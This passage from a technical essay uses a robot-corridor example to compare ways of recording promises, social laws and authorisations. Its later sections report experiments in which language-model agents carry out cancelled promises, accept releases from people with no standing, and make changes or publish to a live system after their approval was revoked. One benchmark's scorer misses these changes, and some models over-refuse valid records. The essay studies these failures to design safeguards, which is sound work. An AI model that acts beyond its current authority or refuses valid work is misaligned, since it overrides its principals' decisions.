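Rewriting has the best figures here, though it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. It also makes replies honest without making the agent more useful. Rewriting removes the promise of a reminder from the reply, but the agent still hasn't scheduled one, even when it has a scheduler.

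### Who may release the agent

A promise that B can keep may still end early. Suppose a third robot, D, radios B that A no longer needs the corridor. Only A can release B from the promise, so if B acts on D's message and enters the corridor, A may be in its way.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether assistants recognise who can release them from a promise, using simulated company group chats. An assistant promises an employee (the creditor) to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Later, someone cancels the request. The assistant should accept the cancellation if it comes from the creditor, a person the creditor has named to decide, or someone the operator's rules authorise. A manager can't cancel the request just because they outrank the creditor.

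The table reports the six models' results as percentages. The first three columns of figures come from runs without any rule about cancellations. The last two give the share of correct responses when a one-paragraph rule states who may cancel. The first of these uses the rule alone, and the second adds a ledger in which the assistant records each promise and its status.

| Model | Dropped, nobody cancelled | Carried out after a valid release | Dropped after an invalid release | Correct, rule | Correct, rule and ledger |
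|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 67 | 18 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 53 | 19 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 61 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 4 | 64 | 63 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 | 58 | 49 | 83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 81 | not tested |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often carried out promises that the creditor had cancelled. In the transcripts, they acknowledge the cancellation, then act anyway a few turns later when the condition comes true. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely did this, but they also dropped promises when someone else cancelled them directly. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague cancelled it and in 97% after a manager did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 83% and 100%. Llama's 61% probably reflects forgetting more than obedience, because it dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them.

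Accepting invalid releases and carrying out cancelled promises need different remedies. A note naming the creditor (the party owed the promise) reduced invalid releases in most models, but it raised Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled promises from 53% to 74% because it still listed the promise as open. When Gemma kept its own ledger, that rate fell to 4%. But without a rule for who may change a promise's status, all five models that kept a ledger recorded invalid cancellations as valid, in 42% to 85% of runs. A record of commitments therefore needs the creditor, the current status and such a rule.

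Most models also revived cancelled promises too readily. When the creditor had cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in at least 67% of runs. In the corridor, that error would only make B wait longer than necessary, whereas the error with D's message could cause a collision.

### Promises that agents could have kept

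In runs where nobody cancelled, models also failed to do things they had promised and were able to do. Wei and colleagues treat these failure rates as a baseline, not a finding. In one of the six task types, the request left out the text of the announcement to be posted, and three models asked for the text instead of posting. One task in six is 17%, so the missing text may account for all of GPT-6.1 Sol's dropped promises, but it can't account for Llama's 64%.

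Unanchored promises are a similar case. In *Empty Commitments*, the open models with a scheduler did not make the scheduling call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for details.

Neither experiment gave the models anything to gain by breaking a promise, so the results provide little evidence about self-interest. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shi, Zhang and others, *Cheap talk, empty promise*, as finding that models in strategic settings break public promises for gain. The best remedy depends on why B breaks its promises. If B does so because going first is worth 2 to it, having to pay 15 may deter it, provided that it weighs the payment. If B forgets its promises, it will pay and forget again, and a ledger would help more.

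Whether A can rely on B's promise depends on how often B forgets, as well as why. Suppose B keeps every promise it remembers and waits at its usual 70% when it forgets. If it forgets 8% of its promises, the lowest rate in the table, it waits with probability 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.976, and A may enter. If it forgets 31%, the probability is 0.907, and A should stay out. A may enter only if B forgets no more than about 16% of its promises. However, the 8% and 31% rates come from assistants that had to remember to take an action, whereas B has to remember not to take one.

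## How is an authorisation recorded, and why is it not a kind of ability?

The site controller has authorised A to use the corridor until 10:00 but has not authorised B. A planner can record this by deleting B's option to enter, by keeping the option and marking its results as violations, or by keeping a separate list of authorisations and checking it before each action. All three methods keep an obedient B out of the corridor, but the first represents B as unable to enter, while the other two represent B as able to enter but not authorised to.

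### Deleting what is forbidden

A social law divides the actions open to each agent in each situation into allowed and forbidden ones. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, write a law as a list of conditions. Each condition belongs to one agent and one action, and the agent may take the action only in states where the condition is true. Anything not on the list is allowed. The corridor needs one entry:

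η(B, Go) = B holds a grant

A program tests the law the same way it tests a binding promise, by deleting the forbidden actions and checking formulas in the remaining model. The formula [η]φ means "φ is true once the actions that η forbids are deleted". [η]⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(A is across) is true, so the law gives A the same guarantee that B's binding promise would.

A condition can be any ATL formula, so a law can refer to abilities, for example by letting B enter only in states where A is able to avoid a collision. Checking a given law takes polynomial time. Finding a law that achieves a stated goal is NP-complete, as Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 1995 for laws with simpler conditions.

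As with B's promise, a planner that keeps only the reduced model will treat an action B should not take as one it cannot take. The false proof has four steps:

1. B holds no grant, so the law forbids B to go.
2. The planner deletes Go from B's actions.
3. In every remaining play, B stays at its end.
4. Therefore B cannot enter the corridor.

The first three steps are sound, but the conclusion leaves out a condition. The reduced model shows only that B stays out if it obeys the law. The corridor has no gate, so B can still drive in at 9:55. Galimullin and Kuijer's notation marks the condition with [η], so [η]¬⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩F(B is across) is true, while ¬⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩F(B is across) is false.

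Deletion also gives odd results when rules conflict. Every agent in a concurrent game structure needs at least one action, so if a law forbids all of an agent's actions in some state, Galimullin and Kuijer treat it as not applying to that agent there. Suppose a second rule forbids B to wait at the mouth of the corridor because it is a fire exit. Together the two rules forbid B both to go and to wait, so both actions remain in the reduced model.

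### When some agents disobey

One reply is to retest the law for each group of agents that might break it, deleting forbidden actions only for the agents assumed to obey. In a 2010 article on robust normative systems, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge studied norms that still work when some agents disobey. The table shows the results of the test for two sets of rules for the corridor. The first contains only the rule about grants, and the second adds a rule that A must keep out while B is at the far end.

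| Who obeys | Can they crash under the grant rule? | Can they crash under both rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | no |
| only B | no | no |
| only A | yes | no |
| neither | yes | yes |

The grant rule prevents crashes only if B obeys it. With both rules, either robot can disobey alone without causing a crash, because a crash happens only if both go. But if both obey, neither ever moves, whereas A could cross under the grant rule alone.

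This test shows what a law achieves when it is only partly obeyed, but not what A ought to do when A expects B to disobey. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) includes that question among fifteen challenges for deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

### Keeping the violation in the model

The second method leaves the game unchanged and adds information about which states are acceptable. *Obligations vs. Abilities of Agents via Deontic ATL* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2004) adds deontic relations to concurrent game structures and deontic operators to ATL. It presents the result informally, as a starting point for discussion. In standard deontic logic, Oφ ("it ought to be that φ") is true if φ is true in every ideal alternative to the current state.

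In the corridor, the acceptable states are *start* and *A across*. The other three (*B across*, *both across* and *crash*) are violations, because B reaches them only by entering without a grant. Three formulas are then true at the start:

- O ¬(B is across). B ought not to cross.
- ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X violation. B can bring about a violation by itself, because if it goes, the next state is *B across* or *crash*.
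- ⟨⟨B⟩⟩G ¬violation. B can also avoid violations for ever by waiting, so the rule doesn't ask for more than B can do.

In the reduced model, the second formula is false.

Keeping violations in the model also lets a planner say what should happen after one. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example about a cottage where there ought to be no dog, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. Similarly, B ought to stay out, but if it enters without a grant, it ought to flash its warning light. Standard deontic logic handles this badly because it sorts situations only into ideal and non-ideal. A ranking works better:

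out, light off > out, light on > inside, light on > inside, light off

B ought to flash its light, given that it is inside, because the light is on in the best situation where B is inside.

This method still doesn't fully record an authorisation. Standard deontic logic defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so anything nobody has ruled on counts as permitted, even on a site that requires a grant. The marks on the states also don't show who permitted what, or until when. And if the controller gave B a grant after A had crossed, *both across* would be acceptable if A went first but a violation if B did, so a modeller would have to split that state in two.

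### A list of grants

The third method stores the declarations themselves. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes each participant's authority by listing the operations it may perform, the binding decisions it may make, the resources these apply to, and any approvals they involve. In one of its banking systems, a case handler can pay directly. In another, the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls such a record a mandate, which the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each grant also specify limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and which approvals it needs.

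A's entry would record that the site controller has authorised A to enter and cross the corridor until 10:00, and that A may not pass the authorisation on. Before A enters, the planner checks that an entry names A, covers this act and this corridor, has not expired, and was issued by somebody entitled to issue it. The list does not record what either robot can do, so the planner keeps the full game alongside it.

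| Question | Deleted actions | Marked violations | Grant list with the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can B drive in at 9:55? | no, which is wrong | yes | yes |
| May B drive in? | no | no | no, it has no grant |
| Who could change that? | not recorded | not recorded | the controller |
| What if B drives in anyway? | not in the model | a violation | an act without a grant |

### "Says" and "speaks for"

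B could send a forged message that reads like a grant, so a planner also needs rules for which declarations count. Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber set out a logic for this in 1992, with two main expressions. "x says s" means that x has made the statement s, whether or not s is true. "x speaks for y" means that whatever x says counts as said by y. Two rules connect them:

(x speaks for y) ∧ (x says s) → (y says s)

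(y says (x speaks for y)) → (x speaks for y)

Suppose the site installs a gate, which receives a message signed with the key K: "A may use the corridor until 10:00." K speaks for the controller, so by the first rule the controller says that A may use the corridor. The gate's settings accept the controller's word about the corridor, so it opens for A. B can sign the same sentence with its own key, but that key speaks only for B, and the gate's settings don't accept B's word about the corridor.

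The second rule describes delegation. If A's grant allowed A to pass it on, A could declare that robot D speaks for A. But this would let D speak for A on every subject, so D could also release B from its promise. A should therefore limit the declaration to entering the corridor.

A delegate should also receive no more authority than its delegator holds. Suppose A tells D that it may use the corridor and the loading bay until 10:30. The controller accepts A's authorisations only for the corridor and only until 10:00, so D may use only the corridor, and only until then. If D received everything A named, A could get around any limit on its own authority by granting D the missing authority and having D do the job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* requires that every further delegation reduce authority and that the record preserve the whole chain back to the principal.

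Abilities follow no such rule, since A may send D because D can do something A can't, such as cross with a full battery when A's is flat. Abilities also combine when agents work together, as Pauly's conditions require. Letting B join A's trip gives the pair new abilities without giving B a grant.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that he called a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority on a user's behalf without checking the user's. The compiler ran on a shared computer and was authorised to write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user asked it to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user had no authority to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

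The same can happen at the new gate. Suppose a maintenance robot, M, is authorised to open it at any time. B asks M to open the gate, M does so, and B drives in. The gate checked M's authority, which was valid, but nobody checked B's.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that cannot be forged and that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have had to hand the compiler a token for the output file, and no token for the billing file would have been available. In the same way, M should open the gate for B only with a token that B supplies. (Security engineers thus use "capability" for a kind of authorisation, while Shoham and most AI researchers use it for a kind of ability.)

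### The power to create a right

Unlike most acts, the controller's message creates a right. In the theory of Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, an institution gives somebody the power to do this by making one thing count as another. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich illustrate the idea in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* with a department where a secretary's signature counts as the employer's. On the site, the controller's message counts as a grant. B may be able to send the same words, but from B they don't count as one.

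Having such a power is different from being permitted to use it. Sileno and colleagues point to canon law, under which priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but may no longer exercise them. Suppose the site manager tells the controller to issue no grants after 9:30, and the controller issues one to A at 9:40. If the manager only forbade new grants, the controller has disobeyed but A's grant is valid, whereas if the manager took away the controller's power to issue them, A has no grant. The message and the radio are the same in both cases, so A has to know which the manager did.

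Many access-control tools do not distinguish between having permission for an action and having the power to perform it. Sileno and colleagues give the example of the MySQL command that grants privileges to database users, which treats the two as the same. Permission can exist without any such power, as when people smoke where smoking is allowed.

Institutional power resembles an ability, and Sileno and colleagues model it as one that an institution gives out to achieve its goals. If a game includes the fact "A holds a grant", the controller's power to make it true can be written as ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X(A holds a grant). The grant that this ability changes is a fact about A, like the position of A's wheels, rather than an ability of A's.

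### Capability, role and declared authority

An agent's role is also a poor substitute for a grant. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates an agent's technical capability and its assigned role from the authority its principal has declared. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) shows why the role is too coarse. A role can set a maximum, such as letting agents in an engineering department read the database. But the same maximum then applies to an agent summarising a help file and one investigating a failure in a live system, although only the second needs the database.

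Shajari also separates lasting authority from permission for a particular request, and both from whether the request is feasible at the moment. For A, the answers could be:

| Question | Answer for A |
|---|---|
| Is it technically capable of crossing? | yes, it has wheels and a map |
| What is its role? | delivery robot |
| What has its principal declared? | it may use the corridor until 10:00 |
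| May it make this crossing, at 9:55? | only if the load has passed inspection |
| Is the crossing feasible now? | no, the battery is at 2 units and it needs 3 |

A request can go ahead only if it is both permitted and feasible. Charging the battery would change only whether the request is feasible. Similarly, a trading agent in Shajari's example may place orders of up to $10,000, but an order for $8,000 also needs clearance from a compliance office. If the office withdraws the clearance while the order is queued, it must not go through, even though the agent's general limit is still $10,000.

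Shajari's system can also reduce an agent's authority when the evidence supporting it no longer applies, for example because markets have become more volatile than in the tests the agent passed. So far, he has tested the system only in scenarios with a simulated broker.

### When a grant lapses during the task

A checks its grant at 9:50, waits for B to move, and reaches the gate at 10:01. By then its grant has expired. A grant can also be revoked before it expires, without warning.

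*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes a change take effect. The service must find one complete justification that is valid at that moment. The justification must include a live grant for exactly this change, and the facts the grant depended on must still be true.

The program must check that a single grant is both live and based on the latest inspection. Suppose the controller issued A one grant based on the 9:00 inspection of the floor and another based on the 9:30 inspection, then revoked the second. If the program checks separately whether any grant is live and whether any grant is based on the latest inspection, the first grant passes one check and the second passes the other, even though no live grant covers the floor as it is now.

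If one service issues approvals and another makes the change, the second has no guarantee that an approval is still in force. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service therefore issues a reservation that expires quickly and works only once. However, a revocation may come too late to stop a reservation that is still valid.

A corridor poses a further problem because crossing it takes time. If the controller revokes the grant two seconds into a four-second crossing, A is already inside and will occupy the corridor whether it stops, continues or backs out. A's grant should therefore state whether A must enter the corridor by 10:00 or be out of it by then, and what A must do if the grant ends while it is inside.

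### Experiments on authority that changes

Santos-Grueiro tested how five language models behave when authority changes during a task. Each model worked on 18 service tasks, such as updating a record. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Midway, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 unless stated, in which the agent finished with an unauthorised change that no check at the service stopped.

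| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The first column overstates the agents' errors, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, checking the data again would have revealed it, but GPT still made 8 unauthorised changes, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. The status tool helped mainly the agents that used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Most of Qwen's failures in runs with a notice happened because it sent its change before the notice could arrive. Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many requests.

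In a second experiment, agents had to fix a bug in a software library, test the fix and publish it. After the agent had read the approval, the owner revoked its permission to publish to the live version without telling it. When nothing checked the grant at the point of publication, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live version in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests every time. When there was a check, it blocked all 12 attempts. In 11 of these runs, the agent then published to a separate test version, which the instructions named as the fallback and for which it had a valid grant.

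Ordinary measures of success can miss actions taken without authorisation. On three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

Models can also be too cautious. In another test, they were told whether a record was still valid and had to commit or abort without checking again. GPT committed only 4 of 215 records marked as invalid, but it also rejected all 54 valid ones.

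The service tasks are synthetic, and each model ran each task only once per condition, so these figures aren't estimates of how often deployed agents exceed their authority. The experiments do support checking an agent's authority when it acts, because even an agent that obeys every notice can act before one reaches it.

The problem grows when agents keep records between sessions, because a stored credential can keep working long after the user meant the access to end. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works related to such agents by the properties of stored information they address. Only 72, about one in six, dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Authority was the rarest of the six properties, even though many of the searches targeted it and related subjects.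 The paper calls its counts scoping estimates, not a census of the field. Only 27 of the works offered any way to undo decisions that stored information had affected, and none reported how often such a recovery succeeds.

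## Can one planner hold all of these at once, and at what cost?

A planner can easily store a battery level, a forecast, a promise and a grant together. Deciding what one implies about another is harder, for example whether B's promise to wait implies that B can wait. Researchers have built several logics that combine some of these notions, so a program can check such inferences.

### Ability and opportunity

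KARO is a framework for knowledge, ability, results and opportunity. The version that van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek, in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, present has three basic formulas for an agent i and an action α:

- K_i φ: i knows φ.
- A_i α: i has the ability to do α.
- ⟨do_i(α)⟩φ: i has the opportunity to do α, and doing α leads to φ.

Ability here concerns the agent's own powers, and opportunity concerns its circumstances. If A's battery is flat, A lacks the ability to cross. If A has a full battery but a cart is blocking the corridor, A has the ability but not the opportunity. KARO combines the three formulas to define "can":

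Can_i(α, φ) = K_i(⟨do_i(α)⟩φ ∧ A_i α)

An agent "cannot" achieve φ by α if it knows that the part in brackets is false. So if an agent doesn't know whether its brakes work, neither "can stop" nor "cannot stop" is true of it.

A KARO agent may commit itself to an action if it knows that φ is one of its goals and that it can achieve φ with that action. The action then goes on its agenda. If A's battery later goes flat, A remains committed to crossing but knows it can drop the commitment, whereas AGENT-0 would delete the commitment automatically.

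KARO also counts moral capacities as abilities. Van Linder and colleagues describe an agent as morally unable to undo a commitment that is still feasible and useful for one of its goals. I think this is a mistake for a planner that has to predict other agents, because it treats B's commitment to its plan as an inability to abandon it. KARO also gives each action at most one next state, so the result of an action can't depend on what B chooses at the same time.

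### Making and undoing commitments

KARO defines its notions through models and has no complete set of axioms. Schmidt and Tishkovsky, in *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes*, drop KARO's operators for goals and choices and give axioms for most of the rest. In their agent dynamic logic, cα is the act of committing to α, and uα is the act of undoing that commitment. An agent can always perform either act, and it is committed to α after cα but not after uα.

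No axiom links an agent's commitments to its abilities, so a model in which B is committed to waiting but unable to wait is consistent. This is the right result if B's brakes have failed. The logic can also express simple contracts. In one example, a student knows he is committed to performing a task whenever the teacher gives it.

The axiom for choices is less convincing. It makes a commitment to "α or β" equivalent to either a commitment to α or a commitment to β. If B promises to wait at its end or back into the side bay, the axiom implies that B is already committed to a particular one of the two, although the promise leaves B free to choose.

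### Competence and disposition

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, add probabilities with a logic called PRTL, which distinguishes trust in another agent's competence from trust in its disposition to act. To find a lower bound on success, competence trust uses the best result among the intentions open to the other agent, while disposition trust uses the worst result among the intentions it might actually adopt. Both average these results over the situations the trusting agent considers possible.

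In their example, Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40 and then either shares it equally or keeps it all. Alice thinks he is equally likely to be an investor, who will share, or an opportunist, who won't. Her trust in his competence to share is 1, but her trust in his disposition to do so is 1/2. Investing therefore gives her an expected 10 dollars, the same as keeping her money. If she used the competence figure as a forecast, she would expect 20.

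Disposition trust ignores how likely the worst intention is, so it is not quite a forecast either. If the investor had even a 1% chance of keeping the money, Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0. Huang and colleagues describe an alternative that uses Alice's own expectations, which would give 0.495 in this case. They also identify restricted versions of PRTL that a program can check efficiently, though checking PRTL formulas is undecidable in general.

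PRTL can represent intentions but not promises from a debtor to a creditor. None of these three logics has an operator for authorisation, so a designer who needs all four notions has to add the missing ones and decide how the four are connected.

### Which inferences to allow

"Ought implies can" means that an agent has a duty only if it can fulfil that duty. The argument for it is that a rule nobody can follow cannot guide anyone's choices. The principle also helps find faulty rules, such as the pair that forbade B both to go and to wait. But suppose B has promised to leave the corridor by 9:50 and deliberately lets its battery run flat at 9:45. If a duty requires ability at every moment, B's duty ends at 9:45 and B has broken no promise. A designer can prevent this by requiring ability only when the duty begins.

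A similar principle is that commitment implies believed ability. This is half of Shoham's good-faith condition, and it makes promises more useful, since A can infer from B's promise to wait that B at least believes it can. The principle fails if B notices its brake failure after promising. B no longer believes it can wait, but the promise still binds it until A releases it. Losing the belief is a good reason to drop a private plan, but if the commitment is a promise to another agent, it is a reason to warn that agent.

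An agent should not automatically intend the side effects it foresees. Van Linder and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their teeth restored but not the pain that comes with it. Likewise, A intends to cross and knows that crossing will use 3 units of charge, but it would not look for another way to drain its battery if the crossing used less. KARO meets this requirement by having an agent select each goal explicitly.

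Necessary means are an exception. If A has to open a gate before it can cross, it should also intend to open the gate. In KARO, an agent committed to the plan "open the gate, then cross" is also committed to its first step. The planner should still predict side effects and check that they are authorised. For example, A is not allowed to block a fire exit, even as an unintended side effect.

Finally, authorisation implies neither ability nor intention. The controller's message doesn't charge A's battery or give A a reason to cross. If a gate opens only for robots with a grant, receiving one does give A a new ability, but that ability comes from the gate's program. A would lose it if the gate jammed, even though the grant was still valid. A grant can also be evidence of intention, since A probably asked for it because it planned to cross, but A may have changed its plans since.

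### One decision, record by record

It is 9:55, and A has to decide whether to enter the corridor. Its planner keeps the following records.

| Record | Entry at 9:55 | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and charge | A at the west end with 5 units, B at the east end, corridor free, a crossing costs 3 units | movement, charging |
| Available actions | each robot can Go or Wait | repairs, faults, new equipment |
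| Beliefs | A believes that B knows A has not crossed yet | messages and observations |
| Predictions | B waits at 70% of meetings without a promise, forgets 8% of its promises and keeps the rest | new evidence about B |
| Commitments | C(B, A, true, B stays out until A has crossed), active | B keeps or breaks it, A releases B |
| Authorisations | the controller allows A to enter and cross, and to be inside until 10:00 | the controller, expiry |
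| Values | crossing 1, collision −20, waiting 0 | A's principal |

The planner then works through these questions.

| Question | Record it reads | Answer | What A could do if the answer were unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a crossing physically possible? | position and charge | yes, A has 5 units and needs 3 | charge, or wait for the corridor to clear |
| Can A guarantee it alone? | available actions | no, B may go | look for evidence about B |
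| Has B promised to stay out? | commitments | yes, and the promise is active | ask B for a promise |
| Does B know A still has to cross? | beliefs | yes, B acknowledged A's position at 9:54 | send the message again |
| Is B likely enough to wait? | predictions, values | yes, 0.976 is above the threshold of 0.952 | wait |
| May A enter now? | authorisations | yes, and a crossing takes 4 seconds | ask the controller |

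The fourth question matters because B's promise ends once A has crossed. If B wrongly believed A had already crossed, it could drive in without realizing it was breaking its promise.

When B forgets 8% of its promises, it waits with probability 0.976, as before. The expected value of going is 0.976 − 0.024 × 20 = 0.496, so A enters. The planner changes A's position to "inside" and its charge to 2 units. B's promise stays active until A reaches the other end, and A's grant doesn't change.

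Suppose instead that A had released B at 9:53. The estimate would fall to 0.7 and A should wait, although its battery, available actions and grant would be unchanged. A planner that stored only "A cannot enter" could not determine whether A needed a charger, a new promise or a call to the controller.

### What the reasoning costs

Most of these steps look up an entry. Only the second requires the planner to solve a game, which has five states. Proving that a property holds in every situation the agents could reach takes more computation. The table gives the worst-case complexity of checking formulas.

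| Method | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| ATL, full information | polynomial time in the size of the model |
| ATL, partial information, no memory | from Δ₂ᵖ-complete to PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, partial information and memory | from EXPTIME-complete to undecidable |
| Rational verification | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic with memory | non-elementary |

The first result comes from Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's 2002 paper on ATL. Jamroga and colleagues report the results for partial information, where the computational complexity depends on the version of the logic. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025), which introduced R-ATL, reports the last two results. Rational verification checks whether a goal is met in some or all equilibria of a game. Strategy logic lets a formula refer to individual strategies, so it can directly define concepts such as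 equilibrium.

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems a program could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any NP problem in one step, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. EXPTIME allows a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input, and 2EXPTIME allows one that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10, the first number is 1,024 and the second has 309 digits. The time needed to solve a non-elementary problem eventually exceeds any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

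These complexity results are not directly comparable because the methods allow different goals. ATL restricts how a formula can combine statements about time. Without that restriction, checking ATL with full information and memory is already 2EXPTIME-complete. Rational verification also allows these unrestricted goals, so its high complexity doesn't come only from reasoning about what agents prefer.

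A weaker notion of rationality can require much less computation. Li and colleagues translate R-ATL, which rules out only strongly dominated strategies, into ordinary ATL. When preferences are stable over time, the formula grows only polynomially in translation, so checking whether a set of R-ATL requirements is consistent is harder than the same check in ATL by at most a polynomial factor.

Adding full epistemic states would make planning undecidable in general. Even agent dynamic logic, which has no probabilities, is EXPTIME-hard, with an upper bound of 2EXPTIME. Schmidt and Tishkovsky call the standard decision procedure useless as a practical method. They leave open what happens if the logic includes further links between its notions, such as the principle that an agent always knows its commitments.

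A designer can avoid much of this computation by keeping the records separate and using a different method for each. The designer can run a slow proof about the corridor's rules before the robots start work, so that during a meeting A needs only the entries in its tables and a short calculation.

### Checking what A relies on

A enters because it expects B to wait. If engineers can inspect B's program, they can check this expectation with the assume-guarantee schemes of Jamroga and colleagues. One of these, for systems where actions can have random results, works as follows:

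1. For each agent in a group, find a strategy that is certain to achieve its part of the task, given a written assumption about its neighbours.
2. Check that the neighbours satisfy the assumption.
3. Fix these strategies and calculate the probability that the whole task succeeds.

In the corridor, A's part is to be inside only while B is outside, and the assumption is that B stays out until A has crossed. An engineer checks that B's program satisfies this assumption. If the floor is wet and A crosses in only 9 of 10 attempts even when B waits, the third step gives a success probability of 0.9.

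The scheme needs the third step because separate success rates can mislead. Robot A may have a 0.9 probability of getting across if robot B waits, and B may have the same probability if A waits. Each calculation is correct under its assumption, but if both robots act on these figures and go, both assumptions are false and the robots crash.

Guarantees that need no assumption about the other agent combine better, but the combined guarantee is still weaker. If A and B can each guarantee their own goal with probability 0.9 whatever the other does, together they can guarantee both with probability at least 0.8, because their failures may occur in different plays. With ten such agents, the same calculation gives a lower bound of zero. Jamroga and colleagues give an example in which two agents each have a guarantee of 0.9 but can never both succeed. This is impossible under their own definitions,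 since at least 80% of plays must satisfy both goals. They are still right that a group can't always guarantee all its members' goals with the same probability that each member can guarantee its own.

Any result the scheme proves is correct, but checking agents one at a time can miss true results. Checking suitable groups of agents together finds the missed results too, but requires larger models. A planner can also store each written assumption with the plan that depends on it. If B's manufacturer updates B's program, the planner can then use the stored assumptions to identify that A's plan for crossing needs to be rechecked.

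### Separate records in drone traffic

Drone traffic management already keeps several of these records separate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) sets rules for U-space, airspace that EU member states designate for drone services. The regulation has applied since 26 January 2023, according to *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024), a compilation by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

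An operator may need a general authorisation or certificate to fly, and the European Commission also requires it to request a flight authorisation before each flight in U-space. The general document doesn't permit any particular flight there, just as A's role as a delivery robot doesn't permit it to enter the corridor.

Another record describes the planned flight. ASTM F3548, a standard for exchanging plans between drone service providers, calls this record an operational intent. It consists of volumes of airspace, each with a start and end time, and has a status, such as accepted, activated or nonconforming. Suppose a gust pushes a drone 40 metres outside its planned volume.

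| Record | Where it is kept | After the gust |
|---|---|---|
| Position | network identification service | 40 metres outside the volume |
| Commitment | operational intent | same planned volume, status now nonconforming |
| Authorisation | flight authorisation | same terms, which the drone no longer meets |
| Prediction | in-flight conflict alerts | a new forecast from the drone's motion |

According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the identification service gives the operator's identity and the drone's location and flight vector. *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) describes how the flight authorisation service resolves conflicts between plans before take-off, while in-flight alerts rely on current motion and possible intent. Other drones therefore don't have to assume that the drone in the gust is still at its planned position.

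Conformance monitoring compares a drone's flight with its authorisation. Imibo's *Regulation 2021/664 U-space Regulatory Framework*, a summary of the rules, lists it as an additional service that each member state can require after a risk assessment. The four mandatory services cover identification, airspace restrictions, flight authorisation and traffic information. A state can therefore require records of what a drone is authorised to do and where it is without requiring this service to compare them. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's guidance covers when the service should alert operators and other service providers.

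Forecasts can help set commitments. Thompson, Xu and Wei (2023), in *One-Shot Strategically Deconflicted Route and Operational Volume Generation*, simulate flights and use the spread of aircraft positions to decide how large the volumes of airspace assigned to each aircraft must be. They call these volumes a "contract". If real flights often leave their volumes, an engineer should improve the forecast and plan larger volumes for later flights. Enlarging a volume after a drone has left it would hide that the drone broke its commitment.

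This approach has had some use in practice. In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration announced that it had authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in shared airspace near Dallas, using traffic management services to keep their flights apart. The authorisation shows that a regulator was willing to rely on such services, but not how often drones keep to their plans.

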